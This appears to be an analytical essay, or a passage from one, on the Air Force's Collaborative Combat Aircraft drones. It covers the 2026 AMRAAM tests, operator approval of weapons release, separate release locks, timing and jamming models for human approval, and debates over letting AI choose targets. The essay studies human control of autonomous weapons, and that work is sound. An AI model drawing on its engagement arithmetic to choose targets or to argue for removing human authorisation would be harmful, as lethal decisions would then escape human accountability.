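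Reports differ on how many companies are writing the mission software. In its February 2026 announcement, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the U.S. Air Force named Collins, working on the YFQ-42, and Shield AI, working on the YFQ-44. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) reports the same pairing. In July, Breaking Defense listed Anduril as a third competitor. The flight tests that the Air Force announced therefore involved two companies, but the competition may have widened since then, and Anduril's own Lattice software played a part in the July missile shot.

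Making mission software easy to swap helps competition but makes testing harder. A successful missile launch with one company's software is weak evidence of how another company's will perform. A single day of training changed how well Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent stayed above its minimum altitude, and replacing the whole mission program is a far bigger change.

### Practice with older drones

The Air Force had already spent years experimenting with the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet drone made by Kratos. On the Valkyrie's sixth flight test, the Air Force Research Laboratory opened its weapons bay in flight for the first time and released a small drone, according to Defense Daily's *Sixth Flight Test of XQ-58A Valkyrie Features First Weapons Bay Release*. The laboratory was testing the doors and the release, and there was no target.

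Later the Valkyrie flew with AI at Eglin Air Force Base. In CBS News' *AI in the military*, Major Trent McMullen, a fighter pilot who flew beside it as a safety escort, described "messaging back and forth with the autonomy on board." The software practised basic tasks such as intercepting another aircraft, and McMullen found it rolled more abruptly than a human pilot would. General Adrian Spain, the head of Air Combat Command, said that drones like this could already fly ahead of crewed aircraft and attack "a complex set of targets" when told to. He answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether AI would make life-or-death decisions.

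Those two statements are compatible if a person picks the targets and the drones work out how to attack them. That still leaves a lot to the drones, including which aircraft attacks which target, from what direction and in what order. The person also has to pick particular targets, because an instruction to attack whatever is defending an airfield would leave the drones to find the targets themselves.

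Pilots have been learning to give such instructions from a cockpit. On 17 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over a Nevada range used a tablet and a data link to direct an MQ-20 drone, in a demonstration that General Atomics and its partners paid for, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. The drone flew a mock combat mission. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that the Air Force expects the F-22 to be the first crewed aircraft to control CCAs.

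A year later an F-22 pilot did the same with Anduril's actual CCA. Trevithick (2026) calls this a key milestone in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*. The pilot gave the drone "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). By November, Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown several CCAs in formation and run them through tactics for fights beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). These are early versions of the team tasks that DARPA wants its AIR agents to learn.

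### The two missile shots

The YFQ-44A fired first, probably on 10 July 2026, the date on an official photograph of the test flight in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes a statement about the test by Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president. He said that the drone took off from Edwards Air Force Base, Anduril's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator ordered the drone to engage that target, and the drone fired an AIM-120 "as instructed". The AIM-120 is the radar-guided missile US fighters use beyond visual range. The target was "digital", meaning an aircraft that existed only as data.

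The YFQ-42A followed in November over the range at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake. D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that it was the first CCA to fire a missile from an internal bay. The Air Force announced the shot on 30 November.

| | YFQ-44A, July | YFQ-42A, November |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | From under a wing | From the internal bay |
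| Target | Simulated | Simulated |
| Who ordered the shot | An operator, according to Anduril | Not stated; earlier flights checked that the drone carried out operators' commands |
| What the software did | Took in the track and carried out the launch | Not stated |
| Also undisclosed | Range to the target, time between order and launch, where the operator was | The same |

Reports disagree about whether the July missile was live. Breaking Defense said it was, while Air Force Times reported that an Air Force spokesperson had told Military Times it was inert. Both could be right if it had a working rocket motor and no warhead. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" but would not give further details, citing security. There was no real aircraft for the missile's radar to find, so it was presumably steering by data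 about the simulated one.

Anduril also called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike". This could mean that the simulated target was over the horizon, or that the operator was. If the operator was, a satellite or another aircraft would have had to relay every order.

A digital target is a sensible choice for a first launch because it lets engineers check that the missile separates cleanly and receives its data without endangering a second aircraft. Late in 2025, Turkey's Kizilelma drone and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat went further, each firing a missile at a physical target drone, as Trevithick notes.

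General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the tests confirmed that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which quotes him, also says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". The two statements are compatible because a person decides that the drone will fire at a given target, and the software then carries out the steps to launch the missile.

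Of a fighter's seven tasks, the drone handled the flying and the mechanics of the launch in the July test. A person chose the target and ordered the shot. Nobody had to identify the target because the testers had created it. There is no public information on how the drone would have broken off the attack.

The next trial is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida in December 2026. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two drones of each model flew about 1,785 miles there from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the unit preparing CCAs for service, said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of the complete CCA chain, with the drones joining crewed fighters in a mock offensive. One of the questions he wanted answered was "Does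 the button I push to say ‘target’ work properly?"

That question suits a small exercise, and it also indicates how early this work still is. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss the test plans before the exercise and would give only limited details afterwards. The drones may therefore do well at Emerald Flag without anyone outside the programme learning what their software was allowed to decide.

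### Orders and permission requests

Officials and companies have each described part of how a CCA would attack another aircraft. Put together, the sequence goes roughly like this:

1. The drone receives a track, a running estimate of where a contact is and where it is heading.
2. Software helps to identify the contact and may recommend an attack.
3. An operator confirms that the contact is hostile and authorises the shot.
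4. The drone carries out the launch within limits that the pilot has set.
5. The missile flies to the target, and the operator may have no way to call it back.

Lieutenant Colonel Borger of Air Combat Command described the second and third steps to the AIAA forum in 2026. The July test had no real contact to identify, so it covered only the order to fire and the launch.

An operator can enter this sequence by giving an order or by answering a request. In July, according to Anduril, the operator gave the drone an order. Test pilots at the AIAA forum described flying with agents that ask permission before a simulated shot. Both arrangements put a human in the loop, but an operator who gives an order has to find the target in her own picture of the battle, while one who answers a request only has to judge whether the agent is right about a contact it has already selected.

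Requests are useful because the agent may notice a threat that a busy pilot has missed. But the pilot may get used to approving them. If the agent has been right 200 times in a row, the pilot will probably check the next request less carefully than the first.

Testers could measure how well pilots catch the software's errors by planting wrong requests in an exercise, such as a request to fire at a friendly jet with a broken transponder, and counting how many the pilots refuse. If testers planted 20 among several hundred correct requests, 18 refusals would mean that the pilots' approval is a real check, while four would mean that it mostly adds delay. The wrong requests would have to be as convincing as the software's real errors, because any pilot can refuse an absurd one.

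A message that contains only "hostile, request fire" gives the pilot no evidence for judging whether the drone is right. The request could also include the contact's recent path, whether it answered the electronic challenge, what else is flying nearby, and which of these facts came from the drone's own sensors. These details would help her judge the request, but each one takes time to read.

### Rules and locks

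The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (February 2026) says that a human retains authority over weapons release "throughout development and testing". The July promise is stronger because it calls human oversight "a foundational principle" of the programme, sets no end date, and says that the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator".

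Both announcements are statements of policy, and neither describes a technical lock, meaning hardware or code that makes a launch impossible without a person's approval. The test aircraft almost certainly have something like this, if only because crewed fighters have a master arm switch and a range safety officer would be very unlikely to accept a drone without an equivalent. The public does not know where such a lock is, what it checks or who can turn it off.

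Before each drone fired, the Air Force flew it with inert missiles to test whether it carried out operators' commands precisely. A drone that fires every time an operator tells it to would pass. To keep the decision to fire with a human, the drone must also never fire without an order, which requires different tests. Engineers would need to send it garbled orders, expired orders, copies of old orders and orders to fire at a target it has since lost, and confirm each time that it does not release the missile. They may well have done so, but the Air Force has not said so publicly.

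A strong lock could work like the run-time monitors described earlier. A small program, separate from the mission software, would control power to the missile's release mechanism. It would supply power only if an authorised operator had approved firing on that specific track and the approval had not expired. The program would be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

Keeping the lock separate from the mission software matters more because that software is swappable. If the lock were part of it, testers would have to examine a new lock from scratch with each new version from Collins or Shield AI. A lock built into the aircraft could stay the same while the companies competed over tactics. The mission software could still attach the pilot's approval to the wrong contact, so the lock would need its own information about which track the pilot had selected.

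A lock that stops a CCA from firing on its own is only as strong as the rules about who may remove it. Clint Hinote, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told CBS News that the US military is investing in the experiments needed for aircraft that "could fire on their own if you gave them that option". Spain said that Americans were not comfortable with full autonomy "yet" and that the Air Force would "certainly not" start with it, but he did not rule it out for later. As far as the public can tell, human control of a CCA's weapons rests mainly on rules, including Air Force rules that the service could change itself.

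The July announcement says that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". This cannot be literally true, because an operator cannot command a drone when it is not receiving her signals.

### A time budget for one approval

Suppose a CCA and an enemy fighter fly straight at each other at 300 metres per second each, a little under the speed of sound at sea level. They close at 600 metres per second, so the time until they meet is

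time = distance / 600

with the distance in metres. At 60 kilometres they have 100 seconds, and at 6 kilometres they have 10.

Now suppose the drone needs 15 seconds to get permission and fire. The request takes one second to reach the pilot's display. The pilot takes 12 seconds to notice it, study it and decide. The reply takes one second to return, and the launch takes another. These numbers are assumptions, since the Air Force's announcements do not give such timings. In those 15 seconds, the two aircraft get 9 kilometres closer.

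| Distance at the request | Time until the jets meet | Distance at launch | Time left after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 100 s | 51 km | 85 s |
| 30 km | 50 s | 21 km | 35 s |
| 15 km | 25 s | 6 km | 10 s |
| 9 km | 15 s | 0 km | 0 s |
| 6 km | 10 s | None; the jets passed each other 5 s earlier | None |

At 60 kilometres, approval takes 15 percent of the available time, which seems acceptable. If the jets start less than 9 kilometres apart, they meet before approval can arrive, however good the pilot is. An engagement that starts that close needs either a decision made in advance or a machine that fires under supervision, as ships' defensive guns do.

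The table leaves out enemy fire, so it makes the drone's chances look better than they are. Suppose both sides' missiles average 1,000 metres per second, so that a missile and the jet flying towards it close at 1,300 metres per second. If the enemy fires at 60 kilometres, just as the drone sends its request, the enemy's missile arrives after 60,000 / 1,300 = 46 seconds. The drone's missile leaves 15 seconds later, from 51 kilometres, and takes 39 seconds, so it arrives at 54 seconds, eight seconds after the enemy's.

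It loses eight seconds and not 15 because the enemy jet kept flying closer during the wait, which shortened the missile's trip:

seconds lost = 15 × (1 − 600 / 1,300) ≈ 8

Under these assumptions, the loss is the same at any distance from which the drone can still shoot. The drone can avoid it by sending its request 15 seconds sooner, at 69 kilometres, so that the answer arrives by the time it reaches its intended firing range. At long range, then, earlier requests can remove much of the disadvantage of human approval. Waiting for approval becomes a real handicap when the drone detects the enemy late, which is more likely against a stealthy opponent.

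Faster radios would barely help, because the pilot takes 12 of the 15 seconds. Even a relay through a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometres up, adds only about a quarter of a second each way. Cutting the pilot's time to four seconds would reduce the total to seven seconds and the distance closed to 4.2 kilometres, but a person with four seconds to read a request is much like the operator described earlier, who is in the loop but has little control. If a pilot answered four drones one after another, the last missile would launch after 51 seconds, and the jets would have closed by more than 30 kilometres.

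While it waits for an answer, the drone can also gain time by turning side-on to the enemy. It then stops contributing to the closing speed, which falls to about 300 metres per second. At that speed, closing 60 kilometres takes roughly 200 seconds. The turn worsens the drone's position, and a missile fired from side-on starts with less speed towards the target.

### What jamming does to the budget

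A jammer floods a receiver with noise so that it cannot pick out the signal. Jamming is rarely all or nothing, so suppose that each message gets through on any one try with probability *q*, and that the sender tries again every three seconds. The request and the reply each need to get through once. On average each takes 1/*q* tries, which makes the average time for the whole exchange

15 + 2 × 3 × (1/*q* − 1) seconds

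An average can hide a lot of failures, so it helps to add a deadline. Say that the drone sends its first request at 60 kilometres and has to fire before the distance drops to 30. That gives it 50 seconds. The normal exchange uses 15, and the remaining 35 leave room for 11 extra tries, or 13 in total. The chance that at least two of the 13 succeed is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>13</sup> − 13*q*(1 − *q*)<sup>12</sup>

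| Chance that one try gets through | Average time to get permission and fire | Distance closed | Chance of firing before 30 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 s | 9 km | 100% |
| 50% | 21 s | 12.6 km | 99.8% |
| 25% | 33 s | 19.8 km | 87% |
| 10% | 69 s | 41.4 km | 38% |
| 0% | Never | | 0% |

Moderate jamming does little harm because approval messages are tiny compared with video and the drone can keep sending them. Even when half the tries fail, permission nearly always comes in time. Under heavy jamming, when only one try in ten gets through, the drone usually misses its deadline. Asking 9 kilometres earlier helps here too, raising the chance of getting permission in time from 38 to about 55 percent.

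The model treats each try as independent, which is probably too optimistic. Real jamming tends to come in stretches, so if one message fails because the drone is flying past a powerful jammer, the next several will probably fail too. But good data links use narrow beams that are hard to jam from the side, which makes failures less likely.

Jamming may also block the pilot's reply but not the drone's request, because jamming works on the receiver and the drone will often be out in front, nearer to the enemy's jammers than the pilot is. The pilot might then approve the request but be unable to get the approval to the drone.

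The drone receives no reply if the pilot is still deciding, has refused, or has sent an approval that got lost. Designers have to decide beforehand what the software does when no reply arrives.

### When nobody answers

The simplest rule for a drone that loses its link is to hold fire. Silence then counts as a refusal, and the Air Force keeps its promise in full. The serious drawback is that an enemy could disarm the whole CCA fleet by jamming it, and would have good reason to buy more jammers. But a drone that cannot shoot can still keep its radar on, draw missiles that might otherwise go after a crewed jet, or fall back until the link returns.

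Holding fire is also less risky when nobody is on board. Hinote told CBS News that with drones "you actually can take more risk", because there is no operator to bring home. He was talking about sending drones into danger, but the same reasoning applies to holding fire. If a $28 million drone is lost because it waited for permission to fire, the military loses money and some combat power, but no crew. The argument fails when the drone is protecting a crewed fighter, because waiting then puts the fighter's pilot at risk.

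A second possibility is to let the drone act on prior approval. If the pilot approves an attack on two particular aircraft before the link fails, the drone may complete it without further contact. Under Directive 3000.09, this still counts as semi-autonomous.

Prior approval goes out of date quickly. If the drone loses track of a jet flying at 300 metres per second for 40 seconds, the jet could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 12 kilometres, an area of about 450 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is about 4,000 square kilometres. Approval should therefore lapse when a set time runs out or the target leaves a set area, as well as when the track breaks. It could also lapse if the target turns for home. Instruments can measure all of these conditions, so a monitor could enforce them.

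The drone cannot detect some other changes. A ceasefire might begin, or the pilot might learn that one of the two contacts is an allied jet. She cannot withdraw her approval once the link is down, so before approving the shot she has to consider whether it would still be right a minute later.

Pilots may already be unable to call back a missile after firing it, which in the example above means for the 39 seconds it takes to fly 51 kilometres. An advance approval valid for 30 seconds extends that period by less than the missile's flight time, but one valid for 20 minutes could extend it by about 30 times the flight time.

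The remaining option is to let the software choose its own targets when the link drops, which requires senior review unless an exemption applies. The drones could then still attack under any amount of jamming, so the enemy would have less reason to jam them. However, choosing targets is the task for which there is the least public evidence of the software's ability.

How often a drone's software is wrong when it labels a contact hostile depends on how many contacts are hostile, as well as on the software's accuracy. For example, a drone might meet 200 contacts over a campaign, of which 10 are enemy fighters and 190 are friendly or civilian aircraft. If its software correctly labels 95 percent of the enemy fighters as hostile and mislabels only 1 percent of the others, it will make 9.5 correct hostile labels and 1.9 wrong ones on average, so about one in six of its hostile labels will be wrong.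 That share would be much smaller over a stretch of sea where every airline had stopped flying, because the drone would meet fewer civilian aircraft.

An enemy would also try to cause more errors. Spain warned that AI "can be fooled" and "can be overwhelmed", and that it guarantees only that it will do something quickly. Decoys and false signals would tend to accompany jamming, so the drone would be choosing alone when its information was worst.

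For now, the best of these policies seems to be prior approval that expires quickly, after which the aircraft holds fire. The software then has to follow a target that a person has identified, and testers can measure how well it does that. Letting the software choose targets would require evidence that it can tell an enemy fighter from an airliner despite jamming and deception. The two missile shots don't provide this evidence because their targets were simulated and there was nothing to identify.

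## Official statements on whether AI will replace pilots

Air Force leaders usually describe AI as a help to people, not a replacement for them. Their position is often summarized as using AI to free up time and manpower while people keep making the decisions. That summary seems to paraphrase several statements, and the closest ones concern desk jobs. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, General David Allvin, then Air Force chief of staff, said at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December 2023 that algorithms should "let the analysts do what only humans can do", by which he meant making the decision.

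In May 2026, Wolfe, the Air Force's senior enlisted leader, said AI could speed up slow work such as promotion boards and award selections (Aviation A2Z, 2026). The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, from April 2026, promises human-machine teaming that "augments" the decisions of people in combat. A summary by New Space Economy lists "human capital liberation" among the strategy's aims for the workforce.

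For combat aircraft, DARPA officially wants its F-16 flights to lead to human pilots who "command and orchestrate" teams of uncrewed aircraft. A pilot commanding four drones has at least as much work as before, but may get much more done.

### Allvin and Wickert, December 2024

Elon Musk, who was about to co-chair a commission on federal spending, had suggested scrapping the F-35 in favour of autonomous aircraft. Asked about this at the Reagan forum on 7 December 2024, Allvin said that the future lay in "the most effective human-machine teaming" and that "Warfare is always a human endeavor", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*. He also suggested that a fully autonomous force would make war "too easy", and he and others thought the technology was not yet reliable or adaptable enough.

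Better software should reduce the worry about reliability, but it increases the worry that war would become too easy, because a government with excellent robot aircraft risks fewer of its own people when it starts a fight.

Two days before Allvin spoke, Brigadier General Doug Wickert, who commanded the wing at Edwards Air Force Base that tests the X-62A, told reporters there that the military might someday "completely rely on robotized warfare". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported him as saying that this could be years, decades or even "centuries away". Defense One's *Robot reality check* quotes him as saying only that "it is centuries away", which omits the possibility that it could happen within years or decades.

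Wickert told the reporters that AI pilots still made "unexpected" choices in flight tests and that a gap remained between simulation and real aircraft. He also asked whether removing humans would make war more likely. The magazine compares robot fighters with self-driving cars, which arrived later than predicted. The comparison was already a little weak in 2024, when Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

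Wickert's estimate that complete reliance on AI is "centuries" away looks far too long. AI pilots went from a simulated contest in 2020 to a real dogfight in 2023, and uncrewed jets were launching missiles by 2026. But complete reliance is a very high standard, and the Air Force can hand over individual tasks long before meeting it. Wickert expected collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) to have "varying levels of autonomy" as trust grew.

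Other forecasts wrongly predicted the end of crewed fighters. Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, says the Air Force was talking about the end of the fighter pilot's era in 2009. In 2015 Navy Secretary Ray Mabus said that the F-35 "almost certainly will be" the last crewed fighter his department would buy. Ten years later the Air Force announced the F-47, another crewed fighter. Moscioni, a Navy pilot, recommends keeping crewed aircraft through the end of the century. The failed forecasts are weak evidence for that recommendation, since they were made before any software could win a dogfight.

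### Niemi's testimony, May 2026

Christopher Niemi testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 12 May 2026. The Defense Department's official video record, *Air Force Leaders Testify on FY27 Modernization, Budget Before Senate* (2026), lists him as a major general. News reports call him a lieutenant general because the Senate confirmed his promotion shortly after the hearing.

Aerospace America has the fuller account of Niemi's remarks, made while discussing the CCA programme. He said that there would come a point when "a robot fighter is better than a manned fighter", and added: "The question is, when will that happen?" He thought it would be "a tragic shame" if the United States met superior robot fighters without a better answer of its own. NDTV's shorter version omits the question about timing and the condition about facing superior robots, which makes him sound more certain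 than he was. Niemi also expected "some disappointments and nasty surprises" from CCAs.

Tabor, Cropsey and Niemi (2026) presented the Air Force's 2027 budget request in their joint written statement for that hearing, *Air Force, Force Structure and Modernization Programs*. They requested $5.0 billion to develop the F-47, and $1.4 billion for development and $1.1 billion for procurement of CCAs. The Air Force wanted to spend twice as much that year on its next crewed fighter as on its drones, although one of the generals making the request expected robots to win eventually. That is reasonable if the changeover is a long way off, or if a crewed jet is worth having as a command post for drones. They also requested money to modify F-22s so that their pilots can act as "quarterback" for CCAs.

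### Kendall, 2023 and 2026

On 16 July 2026, at a roundtable of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, Frank Kendall said to "let the AI do it" once "the AI is doing a better job of deciding who to kill" than a person, as Stassis reports. His condition is about choosing targets rather than flying, so winning dogfights is no evidence that an AI has met it. The relevant evidence would be how often the AI picks the wrong aircraft.

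Kendall had made a different argument in December 2023, when he was still secretary and spoke at the same forum as Allvin. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, because AI would be so much faster. He accepted that people could supervise the AI, but expected them to lose if they tried to intervene. If he was right, a supervisor would have no useful control over individual shots.

"You don't enforce laws against machines, you enforce them against people," he said, and he asked whom to hold responsible for an AI's performance and what institutions must do before fielding it. On this view, the people who test and approve a weapon make the important human decisions before it is used. This approach relies heavily on the Pentagon's senior review, which the public cannot see.

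| Speaker | Date | Prediction about performance | View on authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall, as secretary | 2 Dec 2023 | AI will be faster and more accurate than people | People may supervise, and the law must hold people accountable |
| Wickert | 5 Dec 2024 | Complete reliance on robots is years to centuries away | Add autonomy in steps as trust grows |
| Allvin | 7 Dec 2024 | People and machines together do best | War should remain a human endeavour |
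| Niemi | 12 May 2026 | Robot fighters will be better one day | None in the quoted remarks |
| Kendall, out of office | 16 July 2026 | AI may become better at deciding whom to kill | When it does, let it decide |

### Does better performance justify more authority?

Niemi's prediction could come true without any change in who authorises a shot. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Jackson, who commanded an F-35 test squadron at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that more autonomy might change where the pilot is, but the pilot would still be "somewhere in the chain". He compared this with airliners, which still have pilots even though software could do much of the flying. "I need a human to be responsible, ultimately," he said.

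Kendall's 2026 remark links the two questions, since he would base AI's authority on its performance. There is a good moral argument for this. If software made fewer wrongful kills than people in the same situations, insisting on a human decision would lead to more innocent deaths, and it would be hard to justify that to the victims' families. I would not want to defend Jackson's position if a machine were clearly better in this sense.

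It is hard to show that the condition holds. Suppose experienced operators wrongly call a civilian aircraft hostile once in a thousand times. By the same arithmetic as for the X-62A's flights, software would have to identify about 3,000 civilian contacts in a row without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that it errs less often. Testers could replay recordings of real radar traffic, which would be far cheaper than making 3,000 flights. But such recordings contain far fewer attempts at deception than an enemy would make.

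### Whether AI saves manpower

The Air Force has been short of roughly 2,000 pilots for much of the past decade, so it would welcome technology that needs fewer of them. As early as 2010, its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, promised "manpower efficiencies" from highly autonomous systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he thought the challenge ahead was checking that such systems worked properly.

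Taking the pilot out of the aircraft does not by itself reduce the number of people needed to operate it. A Reaper drone normally needs a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground. Moscioni quotes the Air Force's 2009 announcement that it was training more drone operators than fighter and bomber pilots.

CCAs will still need people. Before he became chief of staff, General Wilsbach said they would get their own squadrons, perhaps including some in the Air National Guard and the Reserve, according to Military Times. In May 2025 the Air Force named Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred home for a CCA readiness unit, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. It expected to need far fewer airmen than for a crewed fleet of the same size, because it would keep the drones ready but rarely fly them.

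That saving is plausible, and it has little to do with AI taking over a pilot's decisions. Human pilots must fly often to stay in practice, which wears out aircraft and adds maintenance work. Software doesn't need practice flights, so the drones can fly less. The people who direct them still need practice, though they can get some of it in simulators.

In combat, CCA drones give each fighter pilot more firepower, but the Air Force still needs as many fighter pilots as before. Major General Joe Kunkel said at a Defense One event that he had wanted a "truck that had extra missiles" flying next to him, and that this was a lot of what the CCA currently is, according to MeriTalk. If a fighter carries four missiles and flies with two drones that carry two each, its pilot has eight missiles to fire instead of four.

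### How many drones one person can direct

The size of this gain depends on how many drones a person can handle. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that flew themselves, and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, the participants performed significantly worse and lost track of the situation. The researchers suggested that performance starts to decline once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

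The 70 percent threshold allows a rough estimate of how many CCAs one person could direct. If each decision takes 12 seconds, as in the earlier example of a pilot approving a shot, a drone that needs one decision a minute takes up 20 percent of a person's time. An operator on the ground with no other duties could direct three drones without passing the threshold. A fighter pilot who spends half her time on her own jet has 20 percent left before reaching it, enough for one drone.

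| Time between decisions for each drone | Share of a person's time per drone | Drones for a ground operator | Drones for a pilot in a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 20% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 6.7% | 10 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 2% | 35 | 10 |

These are averages, but a pilot's workload varies during a mission. Four drones might need almost no attention on the way to the target and then all need a decision within the same ten seconds. A pilot who could easily manage ten drones in transit may be able to manage only one in combat.

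General Spain told CBS News that the Air Force expects to have up to 1,000 AI-piloted aircraft eventually. To direct that many with a limited number of pilots, the service has to reduce the number of decisions each drone needs from a person, mostly by letting the software make more of them. DARPA's plan for its dogfighting programme, as Moscioni quotes it, is meant to divide decisions by type of task. A person may set the strategy, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while the software handles manoeuvres and tactics. This spares the pilot many small decisions but leaves her the ones that take the most thought.

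### When supervision is itself work

The time that a pilot saves by delegating a task is roughly

time saved = *m* − *s* − *p* × *r*

where *m* is the time the task takes by hand, *s* is the time spent watching the software do it, *p* is the chance that she has to step in, and *r* is the time it takes to sort out the problem. If a task takes 60 seconds by hand, needs 15 seconds of watching, and goes wrong one time in ten at a cost of 90 seconds, delegating saves 36 seconds. If she watches the whole time, it costs her nine.

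Test flights are among the uses of AI that take the most pilot time. The U.S. Air Force says pilots sit in the cockpits of the modified F-16s at Eglin to monitor the AI, so each aircraft still needs its own pilot. That is right for a test, but it is little evidence of how much pilot time AI could save later. Smith and Schnell found that pilots with better-calibrated trust had a lower workload. This is more encouraging because it suggests that designers can reduce monitoring without simply telling pilots to trust the AI.

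Software can also create work by producing too much. ExecutiveGov reports that in an Air Force experiment, two AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems within an hour. A person spending ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review them. In practice an officer would save time by reading only the top few for each problem, but the software's ranking would then determine which ones she sees.

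### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or miss a problem because no alarm went off.

In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied experienced airline pilots in a flight simulator. During one flight, the computer displayed a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The great majority of the pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs of a fire that had never appeared.

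Shutting down a healthy engine is a fairly minor mistake on an airliner that can fly on the other one, whereas ignoring a real fire could kill everyone on board, so the pilots' choice was less foolish than it looks. The false memories are more worrying for weapons release, because an operator who approved a bad shot might sincerely report that she had checked it.

The researchers also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did check the automation more and make fewer errors. Making a human "responsible, ultimately", as Jackson wants, may therefore do little to improve accuracy unless training makes operators feel responsible before they press the button.

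In a newer experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, and trained crews may behave differently. But if the pattern holds for airmen, a short introductory course in AI could lead some sceptics to trust it too readily.

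### The argument from rivals

Retired general Clint Hinote told CBS News that militaries everywhere, including America's, will be "pressured to give the machines more leeway" in life-or-death decisions. Describing war games against China, he said "We lose" and explained that American pilots needed to shoot down ten to twenty aircraft for each one they lost just to stay in the fight.

The argument is roughly that a rival whose aircraft can fire without human approval will shoot sooner, and American aircraft that wait for approval will lose. The United States would then have to stop requiring approval, even if it would rather not. Kendall made this argument most briefly in his remark about losing with a human in the loop.

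Hinote's war games do not quite support this conclusion. They are a good reason to buy many cheap aircraft, which Senator Richard Blumenthal also had in mind when he warned at Niemi's hearing that adversaries could mass-produce autonomous systems. A large fleet can still wait for human approval, although, judging by the workload figures above, it would probably need many people.

Spain's reply was that adversaries who let AI make these decisions "do so at their own peril", because it can hallucinate and give "false outcomes" as well as be fooled. Whether he is right depends on the numbers. Take the earlier example of a drone that meets 10 enemy fighters and 190 other aircraft and wrongly labels 1.9 of the others as hostile. Assume that these are friendly jets, that every label leads to a kill, and that losing a friendly jet cancels out killing an enemy one. If an operator catches a share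 *c* of the wrong labels, and waiting for her lets *k* enemy fighters escape, her approval is worth the delay when

1.9 × *c* > *k*

If the delay means losing half an enemy fighter on average, the operator must catch just over a quarter of the software's errors to make waiting worthwhile. If it means losing two, waiting isn't worthwhile by this measure alone, even if she catches every error. But if enemy decoys raise the software's error rate from 1 to 5 percent, there are 9.5 wrong labels, and she only has to catch about a fifth of them to make up for losing two fighters. No such trade is acceptable for airliners, because the laws of war do not let a commander sacrifice passengers to destroy enemy jets.

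The need for speed can justify delegating decisions to software when delay is harmful and the software is hard to fool. At long range, asking for permission earlier avoids much of the delay, which weakens Kendall's argument. His argument is much stronger when a fight starts at close range. The reply to him is also weaker if the operator approves almost everything, because she adds delay and catches few errors.

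American rules are also less strict than the comparison with rivals can suggest. Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon approve weapons that choose their own targets without a human in the loop. A rival gains little from loose rules if its drones shoot down its own aircraft. Niemi's worry about facing better robot fighters is a reason to develop and test such aircraft, but the Air Force could decide separately, after seeing the test results, whether to let them choose targets.

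### Building airmen's trust

Trust was a theme at the Air Force's main annual conference in September 2026, where some of the most direct remarks came from industry. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the anti-drone weapons maker Epirus, said airmen must trust a system when a threat leaves them only seconds. He described a path in which people start in the loop and end up outside it. Colton Wood, another company's technology chief, warned that without better defences "we're just gonna always be on our heels".

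Both were talking about shooting down drones, where the case for speed is unusually strong. The targets carry no people, they often arrive in large numbers, and a mistake over one's own base is usually less serious than mistakenly firing a missile at an airliner. A crew's experience with such a weapon would be little help in judging whether to trust a CCA's choice of target fifty miles away.

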